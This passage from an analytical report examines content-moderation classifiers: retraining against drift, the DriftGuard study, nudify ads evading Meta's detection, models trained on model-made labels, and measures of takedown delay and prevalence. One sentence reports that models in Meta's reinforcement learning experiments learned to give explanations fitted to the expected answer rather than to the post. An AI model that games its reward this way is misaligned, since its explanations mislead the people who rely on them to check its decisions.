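| Every day | 0.5 days | 21.5 days |

Moving from monthly to weekly retraining saves 11.5 days, while moving from weekly to daily saves only three. After that, the platform can save more time only by getting labels sooner. Frequent retraining also makes more work for engineers, who have to test each new model and may have to reset its threshold.

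The alternative is to retrain when an alarm detects drift. This avoids unnecessary work in quiet periods but fails if the alarm misses the change. An alarm can also go off too often. If a system checks seven measures every day and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it will average about two false alarms a month. A platform can also do both, retraining at regular intervals and adding a round when an alarm goes off.

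### Recent data, old data and forgetting

Engineers also have to decide how much old data to keep. If they add 1,000 examples of a new scam to 100,000 older violations, the new scam makes up about 1% of the violations, and the model may learn little about it. If they train only on recent posts, the model may stop detecting abuse that has become rare.

Experiments on ageing classifiers give mixed evidence on whether to keep old training data. Justen and colleagues found that classifiers trained on later newspaper comments did almost as well on earlier ones, which suggests that dropping the old data would have done little harm. In the Persian benchmark *ParsHate*, however, training on all years gave steadier results than training on recent posts alone. Neither experiment involved offenders who could return to an old method once the platform had stopped looking for it.

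One compromise is to give old examples less weight. If the weight halves every 90 days, a year-old example counts about 6% as much as a new one. Engineers can set a minimum weight for examples of abuse that recurs, such as false claims about elections. After a policy change, however, even last week's labels may be wrong, so age is the wrong basis for weighting.

A full retraining starts again from a general model and uses the whole corrected dataset. It is slow, but it removes the influence of labels that engineers have since corrected or deleted. A small update starts from the current model and trains it on a few new examples. One common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large table of the model's numbers, W, unchanged and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables:

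W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here r sets the size of the small tables, B and A, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains about 590,000 numbers, but with r = 8 engineers train only about 12,000. They can do this quickly and often, but the updated model keeps most of the old one's flaws.

Either method can cause forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns a new one. Suppose an update raises recall on a new scam from 20% to 80% but lowers recall on all older scams from 90% to 80%. If the new scam makes up 10% of all scams, overall recall falls from 83% to 80%. The update raises overall recall only if the new scam's share is above about 14%. Offenders may also discover that an old method works again, which would make the loss larger.

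Engineers can limit forgetting by mixing older examples into every update. They can also keep a separate test set for each established kind of abuse and reject an update that lowers recall too much on any of them. Hashes and simple rules for old attacks take few resources to keep running, and retraining a classifier doesn't affect them.

When an LLM applies a written rule, staff can change the LLM's instructions instead of retraining it. The model loses nothing it learned in training, but a sentence added for one new case can alter its decisions on others. The platform therefore still needs to rerun its old test sets after each edit.

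### What a drift alarm can detect before labels arrive

Xin and colleagues designed DriftGuard to decide when a classifier needs an update and which examples to use. It compares a new batch of comments with an older reference batch on seven measures, and triggers an update if any of them passes its limit. Four of the measures need no labels. One of these is the classifier's average uncertainty, calculated from the score p that it gives each comment:

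H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 when the score is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as the score approaches 0 or 1. The researchers tested the measures on later comments from news sites and on hate speech that people had written to be difficult for detectors.

| Measure | Needs labels? | Later news comments | Difficult hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in wording | No | 0.08, no alarm | 0.28, no alarm |
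| Change in average uncertainty | No | +0.01, no alarm | +0.22, alarm |
| Change in average score | No | −0.001, no alarm | +0.14, alarm |
| Change in share flagged as toxic | No | −0.1 points, no alarm | +16.5 points, alarm |
| Change in share attacking people's identity | Yes | +3.3 points, alarm | Not available |
| Change in average identity-attack score | Yes | +0.03, alarm | Not available |
| Change in share that is toxic but missed | Yes | +1.2 points, alarm | +13.1 points, alarm |

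For the later news comments, only the measures that need labels triggered an alarm. The overall wording had hardly changed, and the classifier was about as confident as before. On the difficult hate speech, three label-free measures did so too, because the classifier was much less certain and flagged far more comments. Label-free measures can therefore warn staff about a large, obvious change before labels arrive, but they may miss a small one.

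A new code word is probably harder to detect. If the classifier confidently scores such a post at 0.02, the post's uncertainty is only 0.14, which lowers the average uncertainty. A rare variant also has little effect on any platform-wide average. If one post in a thousand belongs to a new variant and its score jumps from 0.02 to 0.5, the average score rises by about 0.0005, far below DriftGuard's limit of 0.03. Measuring smaller groups of similar posts would make the change easier to see but would also produce more false alarms.

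User reports can reveal changes in offenders' methods that the classifier's scores do not. Meta tracks scam reports per million ad views because it has found this measure more resilient to changing tactics than measures based on content or behaviour. When reports of ads misusing celebrities' images rose, Meta responded by introducing facial recognition for such ads. But the company acknowledges that people underreport scams, and victims of a convincing scam may not report it at all.

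#### DriftGuard's updates

After an alarm, DriftGuard updates the classifier with LoRA on 800 labelled comments. The target mix is 280 toxic comments with low scores, 200 toxic comments about people's identity that the classifier is likely to miss, 200 harmless comments with high scores and 120 comments on which the classifier is uncertain. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on the later news comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on the difficult hate speech. Updating on 800 randomly chosen comments, balanced between toxic and harmless, raised recall to 85.0% and 81.7% respectively.

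The benefit of choosing the comments is less certain than these figures suggest. The toxic comments that the classifier missed made up 7.9% of the difficult test set after the random update and 8.1% after the selective one. Fewer misses on the same test set should mean higher recall, but the reported recall is lower after the random update. If the number of misses is right, recall after the random update was about 86%, slightly better than after the selective one.

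Part of the improvement may also have come from a new threshold. The researchers set the updated classifiers' thresholds on labelled comments from the new data, aiming to catch 85% of toxic comments, but left the original classifier's threshold unchanged. Resetting the original classifier's threshold alone might have recovered some of the lost recall. On the difficult comments, the published figures imply that the selective update also raised the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged from about 63% to 71%. This share did not rise on the news comments.

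The experiment assumed that labels for the recent comments already existed. It also tested the updated classifiers only on new data, so it doesn't show whether they could still detect older abuse.

### Advertisements for "nudify" apps

"Nudify" apps use AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. Meta clarified its ban on promoting these apps in about 2024, before most of the events described here. Some advertisers got around the ban by using harmless-looking pictures that Meta's nudity detector would not flag, and others quickly replaced blocked websites with new ones.

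In June 2025, Meta announced a detector for nudify app ads that works even when the ads contain no nudity (Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2025). It also began to match copies of known ads, expanded the list of terms its systems look for and shared the addresses of nudify sites with other companies. To deter further attempts, Meta sued the maker of an app called CrushAI, which had run more than 87,000 ads across at least 135 Facebook pages, according to The Next Web (2026). In September 2025, Meta sent legal warnings to 46 other companies.

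Meta then removed over 344,000 nudify ads from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026, about 3,700 a day. Its systems could therefore find the ads in large numbers, but the total doesn't measure what share they found or how many people saw the ads before they were removed.

*Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*, an audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, counted over 25,000 such ads in 2025. At least 4,431 ads had appeared since 4 December, a period that partly overlaps with that of Meta's 344,000 removals. Meta may have removed some of the 4,431 later, so the two numbers can't be combined to estimate recall.

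A later audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026), found 11,336 ads that had run since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them but took no action against 1,616. At least 5,909 ads, or 52%, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and shared with Meta. Meta replied that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around moderation.

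Adaptation may explain many of the other ads, but it is a weak explanation for these 5,909. Meta could have looked for the known websites and publishers without new labels or a better classifier. Its ad review may not have checked for them, or the advertisers may have disguised the link well enough to evade automated checks. Either way, faster retraining alone would probably not have solved the problem.

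The Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit, suggests that Meta's business interests play a part. Its report *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* (July 2026) traced more than 7,600 nudify ads on 43 Facebook pages to GatherOne, one of Meta's main advertising partners in China. At least two dozen pages linked to GatherOne kept advertising after Meta removed some of their ads. One page ran another 340 ads after Meta removed one of its ads for breaking rules on child sexual exploitation.

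The group also cites a Reuters report, based on internal documents, that Meta does not act immediately when its systems flag ads from its Chinese partners. If that is right, the ads ran because of an enforcement decision, not because a detector missed them. According to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026), Meta disputed the accuracy of the Reuters report and says it takes aggressive steps against nudify apps. The public evidence doesn't show how many of the ads Meta's systems flagged before they ran.

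In September 2026, the Tech Transparency Project reported that Meta had run more than 300 ads that year containing suspected child sexual abuse material, mostly made with AI. Most promoted AI apps, many of which could digitally undress people. The ads reached over 29,000 people. Meta had removed about half by 1 September and removed the rest after an alert, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026).

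Meta announced further changes in October. The Pioneer's *Meta deploys AI tools to curb child abuse ads* (2026) describes an LLM that looks for harmless-seeming ads likely to lead people to illegal material. Meta also improved its checks on where an ad leads and its detection of banned users who return with new accounts. These measures target things that are harder to change than a picture, as does the company's plan to increase verified advertisers' share of its advertising revenue from 70% to 90% by the end of 2026. It's too early to tell from outside audits whether the October changes reduced nudify ads.

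### Who supplies labels when models make most decisions

Retraining works only if the labels contain information that the current model lacks. When human reviewers made most decisions, they could correct the model and supply such labels as part of their work. As LLMs take over review, more of the labels will come from models.

Suppose an LLM recognises 60% of a new kind of abuse and labels the other 40% as harmless. If engineers train a smaller classifier on those labels, it will learn to label many of these posts as harmless. If they also test it against the LLM's labels, it can score close to 100% while missing the same 40%. Another round of training on the classifier's own decisions would not correct the error. The error could grow if each new model learned the previous one's mistakes and added some of its own.

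Some findings make this risk plausible. TikTok found that LLMs often make the same mistakes, so a vote among models may not correct an error. In Meta's reinforcement learning experiments, models learned to produce explanations that fit the expected answer rather than the post. But none of these experiments followed a moderation model through several rounds of training on its own decisions, so a steady decline is still an inference.

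There is also evidence against a general decline. In one project on media bias, classifiers trained only on LLM labels did about as well as those trained on expert labels. Meta's precision estimates, which rely on human checks, also did not generally fall as LLMs took over more of the reviewing. But a model that had learned to miss a new kind of abuse could still have high precision.

Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its experts still design, train and evaluate its AI systems. In March 2026, the company also announced that it would use AI to help measure how often users see violations. Meta has not made clear how much of the labelling for this measurement people will still do. If similar models both enforced a rule and measured the remaining violations, they could miss the same posts, and the published figure would be too low.

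Human labels can shift too. Meta's estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. The company attributes the apparent increase to the effect on labels of better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked. A platform that replaced reviewers with an LLM could see a similar rise or fall without any change in the abuse. If the reviewers and the LLM labelled the same sample for a while, the platform could measure how much of the difference came from the switch.

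Users' reactions provide labels that don't depend on the model's predictions. Besides reports, Stein and colleagues used signals such as deleted posts and rejected friend requests. Facebook also kept small "holdout" groups, in which it recorded the classifier's decision but took no action. If the classifier flagged a friend request as unwanted, engineers could check whether the recipient rejected it. Holdouts test the classifier's positive decisions against real outcomes, but they deliberately expose some people to abuse. That may be acceptable for unwanted friend requests, but not for threats or fraud.

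Groups of users can also manipulate these signals. Facebook limited how often people could report and gave more weight to those with a good reporting record. That protects the platform against false reports, but a victim of a new fraud may have no record, so their report may carry less weight.

Meta's October measures include an AI agent that probes its defences for weaknesses. Such an agent can quickly produce test cases, and any case it designs to break a rule is already labelled. It will probably be better at finding variations of known methods than methods no model has learned. Offenders and outside investigators can supply examples of new methods, as the nudify audits did, but the platform has to use them.

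Reviewers therefore remain useful even when an LLM makes fewer mistakes on average than they do. They should probably prioritise posts where the model and users disagree, unfamiliar groups of posts, and a small random sample of the posts the model allowed. Engineers should keep some of the reviewers' labels out of training, because a model's score on examples it has learned is weak evidence of how well it will handle the next change in tactics.

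## Measuring the delay and the harm it lets through

Platforms publish a lot about how much content they remove but very little about how long new kinds of abuse go undetected. To judge whether a platform responded quickly, an outsider would need to know when a new kind of abuse began, when the platform started detecting it, and roughly how many people saw it between those dates.

### Dates that define the delay

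Suppose people start posting a new coded insult on 1 March.

| Event | Invented date | Who can date it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First appearance | 1 March | The platform, by searching old posts once it knows what to look for. Outsiders sometimes can, if the posts are public and still online |
| First notice | 15 March | The platform, or whoever alerted it |
| First removal | 20 March | The platform, the author and anyone who was already watching the post |
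| Stable automated detection | 19 April | The platform. Outsiders can estimate it by collecting new examples and checking how long they stay up |

Detection counts as stable here from the first day of a two-week period in which the detector catches at least 80% of new examples within an hour. Other thresholds would also work, but a platform should set them in advance so that it can't later pick whichever date looks best.

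The platform in the example took 14 days to notice the insult, 19 to remove a first post containing it and 49 to detect it reliably. The first removal is weak evidence of success, because a reviewer may have removed one post while thousands stayed up. The 49-day delay matters most to users, but to measure it the platform needs some way of finding the posts its detector missed.

Researchers more often measure the time from posting to removal for individual posts. This can mislead, because posts that stay up have no removal time. Suppose software removes 20 of 100 insults within a minute and leaves the other 80 up. The median delay is under a minute. If the platform improves its detector and removes the other 80 a month later, the median rises to a month, although users are better off. A fairer measure is the share of all known examples still visible after a given time, such as a day.

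### Speed and coverage on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky publishes a log of the moderation tags it attaches to posts. Many of these tags hide the post or put a warning on it. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) measured how long each of 10.6 million tags from 2025 took to arrive. They also judged a sample of about 111 posts for each kind of harm.

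| Tag | Median delay | Share of tagged posts the researchers judged harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pornography | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 92% |
| Rudeness | 8.4 days | 51% |
| Threats | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerance | 13.0 days | 67% |

Software applies most of the fast tags, while Bluesky's transparency report confirms that moderators apply the three slow ones by hand. Agreement on rudeness was low partly because nearly all of those posts were replies, which the researchers read without the rest of the conversation.

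Bluesky's tags are fast, but they miss most harmful posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had tagged six. That is a recall of 22%, though with so few harmful posts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 41%. Bluesky tagged six of the ten posts in the categories that software handles and none of the other 17.

Late training labels don't explain all of these misses. Singh and colleagues searched for untagged images that resembled tagged ones and found 36 that were harmful. In 22 of them, the classifier detected something relevant but scored it below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, it gave high scores to features, such as cleavage, that Bluesky's published rules don't use. Engineers could catch such images by changing a threshold or a rule, but this would cause more false alarms.

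### The proactive rate and Facebook's 2021 estimates

The proactive rate is the share of removed content that a platform found before a user reported it. It excludes posts that stay up. If software finds 39 of 1,000 violations and a user's report leads to the removal of one more, the proactive rate is 97.5%, but the platform has removed only 4% of the violations.

Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, put Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech at over 97%, up from 23.6% when the company first reported it. An internal study from the same year, which Haugen copied before she left, estimated that Facebook might act on as little as 3–5% of hate and about 0.6% of violence and incitement, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) contrasted a similar internal estimate, of less than 5%, with Mark Zuckerberg's testimony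 to Congress that the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds.

Rosen replied that removals were the wrong focus, because Facebook also limits the reach of posts that it isn't sure enough to remove. He said hate speech made up only about 0.05% of content views, about half its level three quarters earlier. But he conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". His figures and the leaked ones can all be right, because they have different denominators: removed posts, all hateful posts and all views.

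The leaked estimates are five years old and don't show how much Meta misses today. The company still cites proactive rates, however. Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it had acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 and had found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. The committee had asked about misinformation, for which Meta said it could not provide a comparable prevalence figure. New abuse that neither software nor users recognise doesn't change the proactive rate, because selective labelling keeps it out of both the numerator and the denominator.

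### Why prevalence barely registers new abuse

Prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content, is a better measure because it includes what the platform missed. Facebook (2019) compared it to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company estimates it by labelling the content seen in a sample of views, so a post counts more the more often it is viewed.

The sample is too small to detect a rare new harm reliably. Suppose a new variant accounts for one view in a million. On a platform with 100 billion views a day, that is 100,000 views a day, but a sample of 100,000 views would probably contain none of them. Meta typically publishes prevalence as a range 0.01 percentage points wide, or one view in 10,000. The variant would have to become a hundred times as common to move the figure by the width of that range. A quarterly average also dilutes the effect of a campaign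 that lasts six weeks.

#### Changes in how people label the sample

Measured prevalence depends on the people who label the sample as well as on the content. In March 2026, Meta attributed an apparent rise of about half in nudity on Instagram to changes in reviewer training and workflow. It had given the same explanation a quarter earlier for reported increases in nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and in bullying on Facebook. Better training also raised the measured amount of violent content on Facebook in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

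If the better-trained reviewers were right, the earlier figures were too low. Meta could show how much too low by having reviewers relabel an old sample with the new method and publishing both results.

Meta planned to start using AI in its measurements with the figures for the first half of 2026. It credits LLMs with the fall in nudity on Facebook, but doesn't say in its overview whether AI also labelled the samples. If it did, part of the fall could come from the change in measurement. Meta attributes a rise in violent content on both apps over the same period to world events, so prevalence can also rise when detection hasn't got worse.

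#### Errors when an LLM does the labelling

Pinterest already measures prevalence daily with an LLM, and Dobi and colleagues show how the LLM's mistakes affect the result. If p is the true prevalence, r the LLM's recall and f the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, the measured prevalence is

m = r × p + f × (1 − p).

With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, the measured figure is 0.19%, nearly double the truth. If people check enough of the LLM's labels to estimate r and f, the platform can recover the true figure:

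p = (m − f) / (r − f).

This correction works for an established category, but it doesn't reveal a new variant that the LLM always labels as harmless unless the people checking its labels happen to see and recognise an example. Pinterest has staff check sudden rises before trusting them, but a variant that the LLM misses doesn't cause a rise.

When Pinterest's staff confirm that the LLM has been mislabelling, they also correct the figures for past days. A platform could do the same for new abuse. Once staff learned to recognise a coded insult, they could relabel stored samples from earlier months to estimate when it began to spread and how many views it received. For a very rare variant they would need larger samples or a targeted search.

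### How many views a removal prevents

A post gets most of its views soon after it appears. If the rate at which people view it halves every h hours, removing it after t hours prevents this share of its views:

2^(−t/h)

If a post has a half-life of six hours, removing it after six hours prevents half of its views, and removing it after a day prevents about 6%. The table applies the formula to half-lives used in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023). Those half-lives come from an earlier study of ordinary posts.

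| Platform and half-life | Removed after 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 1 day | After 1 week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, 24 minutes | 18% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Facebook, 105 minutes | 67% | 9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Instagram, 20 hours | 97% | 81% | 44% | 0.3% |
| YouTube, 8.8 days | Over 99% | 98% | 92% | 58% |

On these figures, a day's delay makes removal nearly useless on Twitter but hardly matters on YouTube. However, the formula underestimates the benefit of late removals, since real posts often keep getting some views long after they go up. It also ignores resharing, through which one post leads to others.

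Schneider and Rizoiu included both effects in a model fitted to tweets from the second half of 2022. One set contained 479,051 posts with the hashtag #climatescam, and the other 278,899 posts with #americafirst or a close variant. The researchers assumed that harmful posts spread like the rest of the discussion, and they didn't judge which tweets were harmful.

In the model, each harmful post leads directly to n others on average. If n is below 1, a post starts a chain that averages 1 / (1 − n) posts, including the first. For #climatescam, n was typically 0.75, which gives a chain of four. Removing every harmful post 24 hours after it appears lowers n only to about 0.65, but this shortens the chain to 2.8 posts, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, where n was 0.44, the reduction was 13%, and the platform would have had to act within 2.2 hours to reach 20%. Late removal therefore achieves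 more against content that people reshare heavily, because each post it prevents would have led to more posts.

A platform can also act against a whole topic at once. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated removing every post that matched a false story. Acting within 30 minutes cut the number of posts by 94%, and acting after four hours by 56%. These results assume that the platform can find the story, check it and remove every matching post in that time, which is optimistic for anything new.

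### Facebook removals around the Capitol riot

In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues estimated how much actual post removals achieved before and after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They used daily records of public posts on the Facebook pages of 2,551 American news publishers and commentators. When a post disappeared from the records, they treated its last recorded appearance as the time of removal.

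The researchers couldn't see view counts, so they measured engagement by counting comments, shares, and reactions such as likes. They used the surviving posts on the same page to estimate how much more engagement each removed post would have received. In a test on 10,000 surviving posts, their predicted total was within 5% of the actual total.

| Period of removal | Individual posts removed | Median time online | Engagement prevented |
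| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 December–3 January | 3,843 | 21 hours | 21.2% |
| 4–11 January | 1,171 | About the same | 25.8% |
| 12–15 January | 2,300 | 24 hours | 14.9% |

Posts on these pages received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, so a removal at 21 hours came late. The half-life formula gives a similar answer. That rate of engagement implies a half-life of about nine hours, so removal at 21 hours should prevent about 20% of engagement. The close match is partly luck, because the real removal times varied widely.

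Of the posts Facebook removed, viral ones stayed up longest. It removed only 61 of them in the first period, after a median of 24 hours online, but they had collected 45% of all engagement with removed posts.

On 11 January, Facebook announced that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of those who disputed the election result. The next day it began to remove much older posts. Of the posts removed between 12 and 15 January, 1,075 had been online for more than 30 hours, and removing them prevented just 0.6% of their expected engagement. Some of these posts may not have broken any rule until the announcement, so a better detector might not have led to their removal any sooner.

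Removing old posts can produce a large removal count but prevent very few views. Suppose people post a new insult 1,000 times a day for three weeks before a detector is ready, and the half-life of a post's views is six hours. Removing all 21,000 old posts prevents about as many views as 360 of them would receive in total. Nearly all the benefit comes from the detector catching later posts.

The study overstates the effect of removals in some ways and understates it in others. Because the researchers checked each post only once a day, some posts stayed up longer than they estimated, so removing them prevented less. But they also couldn't see posts that Facebook blocked before publication and often missed those it removed within hours, which are its most effective removals. They couldn't tell for certain who had deleted a post, although the similar timing across pages suggests that it was mostly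 Facebook.

*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, covered news providers' posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Removals prevented 24–30% of the predicted engagement. Edelson told Northeastern University (2025) that most of the removed posts were some form of spam, so the result describes routine moderation better than it describes the response to new abuse.

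### Evidence from the Digital Services Act

The EU's public database of moderation decisions records when a user posted an item and when the platform acted. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used it in *Audit of takedown delays across social media* to study content that five platforms had marked as illegal in 2024. They estimated average delays by fitting a curve to the data, but the curve gives too little weight to the longest delays, so the true averages are probably higher.

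| Platform | Decisions studied | Estimated average delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

This ranking is unfair because the platforms removed different things. Copyright cases made up 92% of YouTube's decisions and took 276 days on average. For hate speech, YouTube averaged 12 days and TikTok 10. TikTok's averages ranged from one day for child endangerment to 54 days for fraud. The study also covers only a small part of moderation, since platforms attribute more than 99% of their decisions to their own rules rather than the law.

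In 2024, most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before the content is detected or reported. A company can therefore act on every notice within a day and still leave illegal posts up for weeks. The database has no field for the time of detection or notice, so it can't be used to confirm their inference.

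The researchers also simulated removal on a network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts. An average delay of one day reduced views of illegal content by about 60%, much more than the 13–29% Schneider and Rizoiu calculated for removal after 24 hours. The two models differ in many ways, but one reason for the gap is that an average of one day includes many removals within the first few hours. With a six-hour half-life, removing every post after exactly 24 hours prevents 6% of views. Removal prevents 27% if delays have the same average but vary as they do in the simulation, so the average delay alone is a poor guide to harm.

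The DSA reveals even less about mistakes by automated systems. It requires platforms to publish "indicators of accuracy" for these systems, but in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy considers the results so far essentially meaningless. For instance, TikTok's precision figure can't be compared with Meta's reversal rates.

Davy uses Meta's removals of nudity in late 2024 to illustrate the problem. Meta's enforcement actions roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests that Meta removed more innocent posts, but it doesn't show how many. Meta has published estimates of its overall precision since December 2025, which fills one of the gaps Davy identifies, but it still doesn't publish recall.

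The database is also little help in tracking a new kind of abuse. Entries don't include the post itself, and a new insult would fall into a broad category such as hate speech. Posts the platform missed have no entry.

### Data that platforms still don't publish

Truong and colleagues want each entry to include the time of detection or notice and some measure of the post's audience. Goldstein and colleagues want companies to report how many people saw a post before its removal, and what share of its likely audience the removal kept from seeing it. Both proposals would show how much harm the removed posts did, but they leave out posts that were never removed.

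For new abuse, platforms would also have to publish when it first appeared, when it was first noticed and when detection became stable, along with estimated recall for each week in between. The estimate would need a sample that includes posts the detector did not flag, with separate results for large and small languages. Facebook disclosed how many known copies of the Christchurch video had got past its block, but companies rarely release such figures. The results Meta has released from its LLM tests cover mistakes and violations found, but not how long a new kind of abuse stayed up.

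Until platforms publish such data, outsiders can measure some of the delay. Goldstein and colleagues recommend checking public posts every hour for the first three days and nightly after that, and saving images and videos so that researchers can later see what a platform removed. This works only for abuse researchers already know how to find. The DSA also lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, but Davy expects it will be some time before anyone knows what researchers can learn this way.
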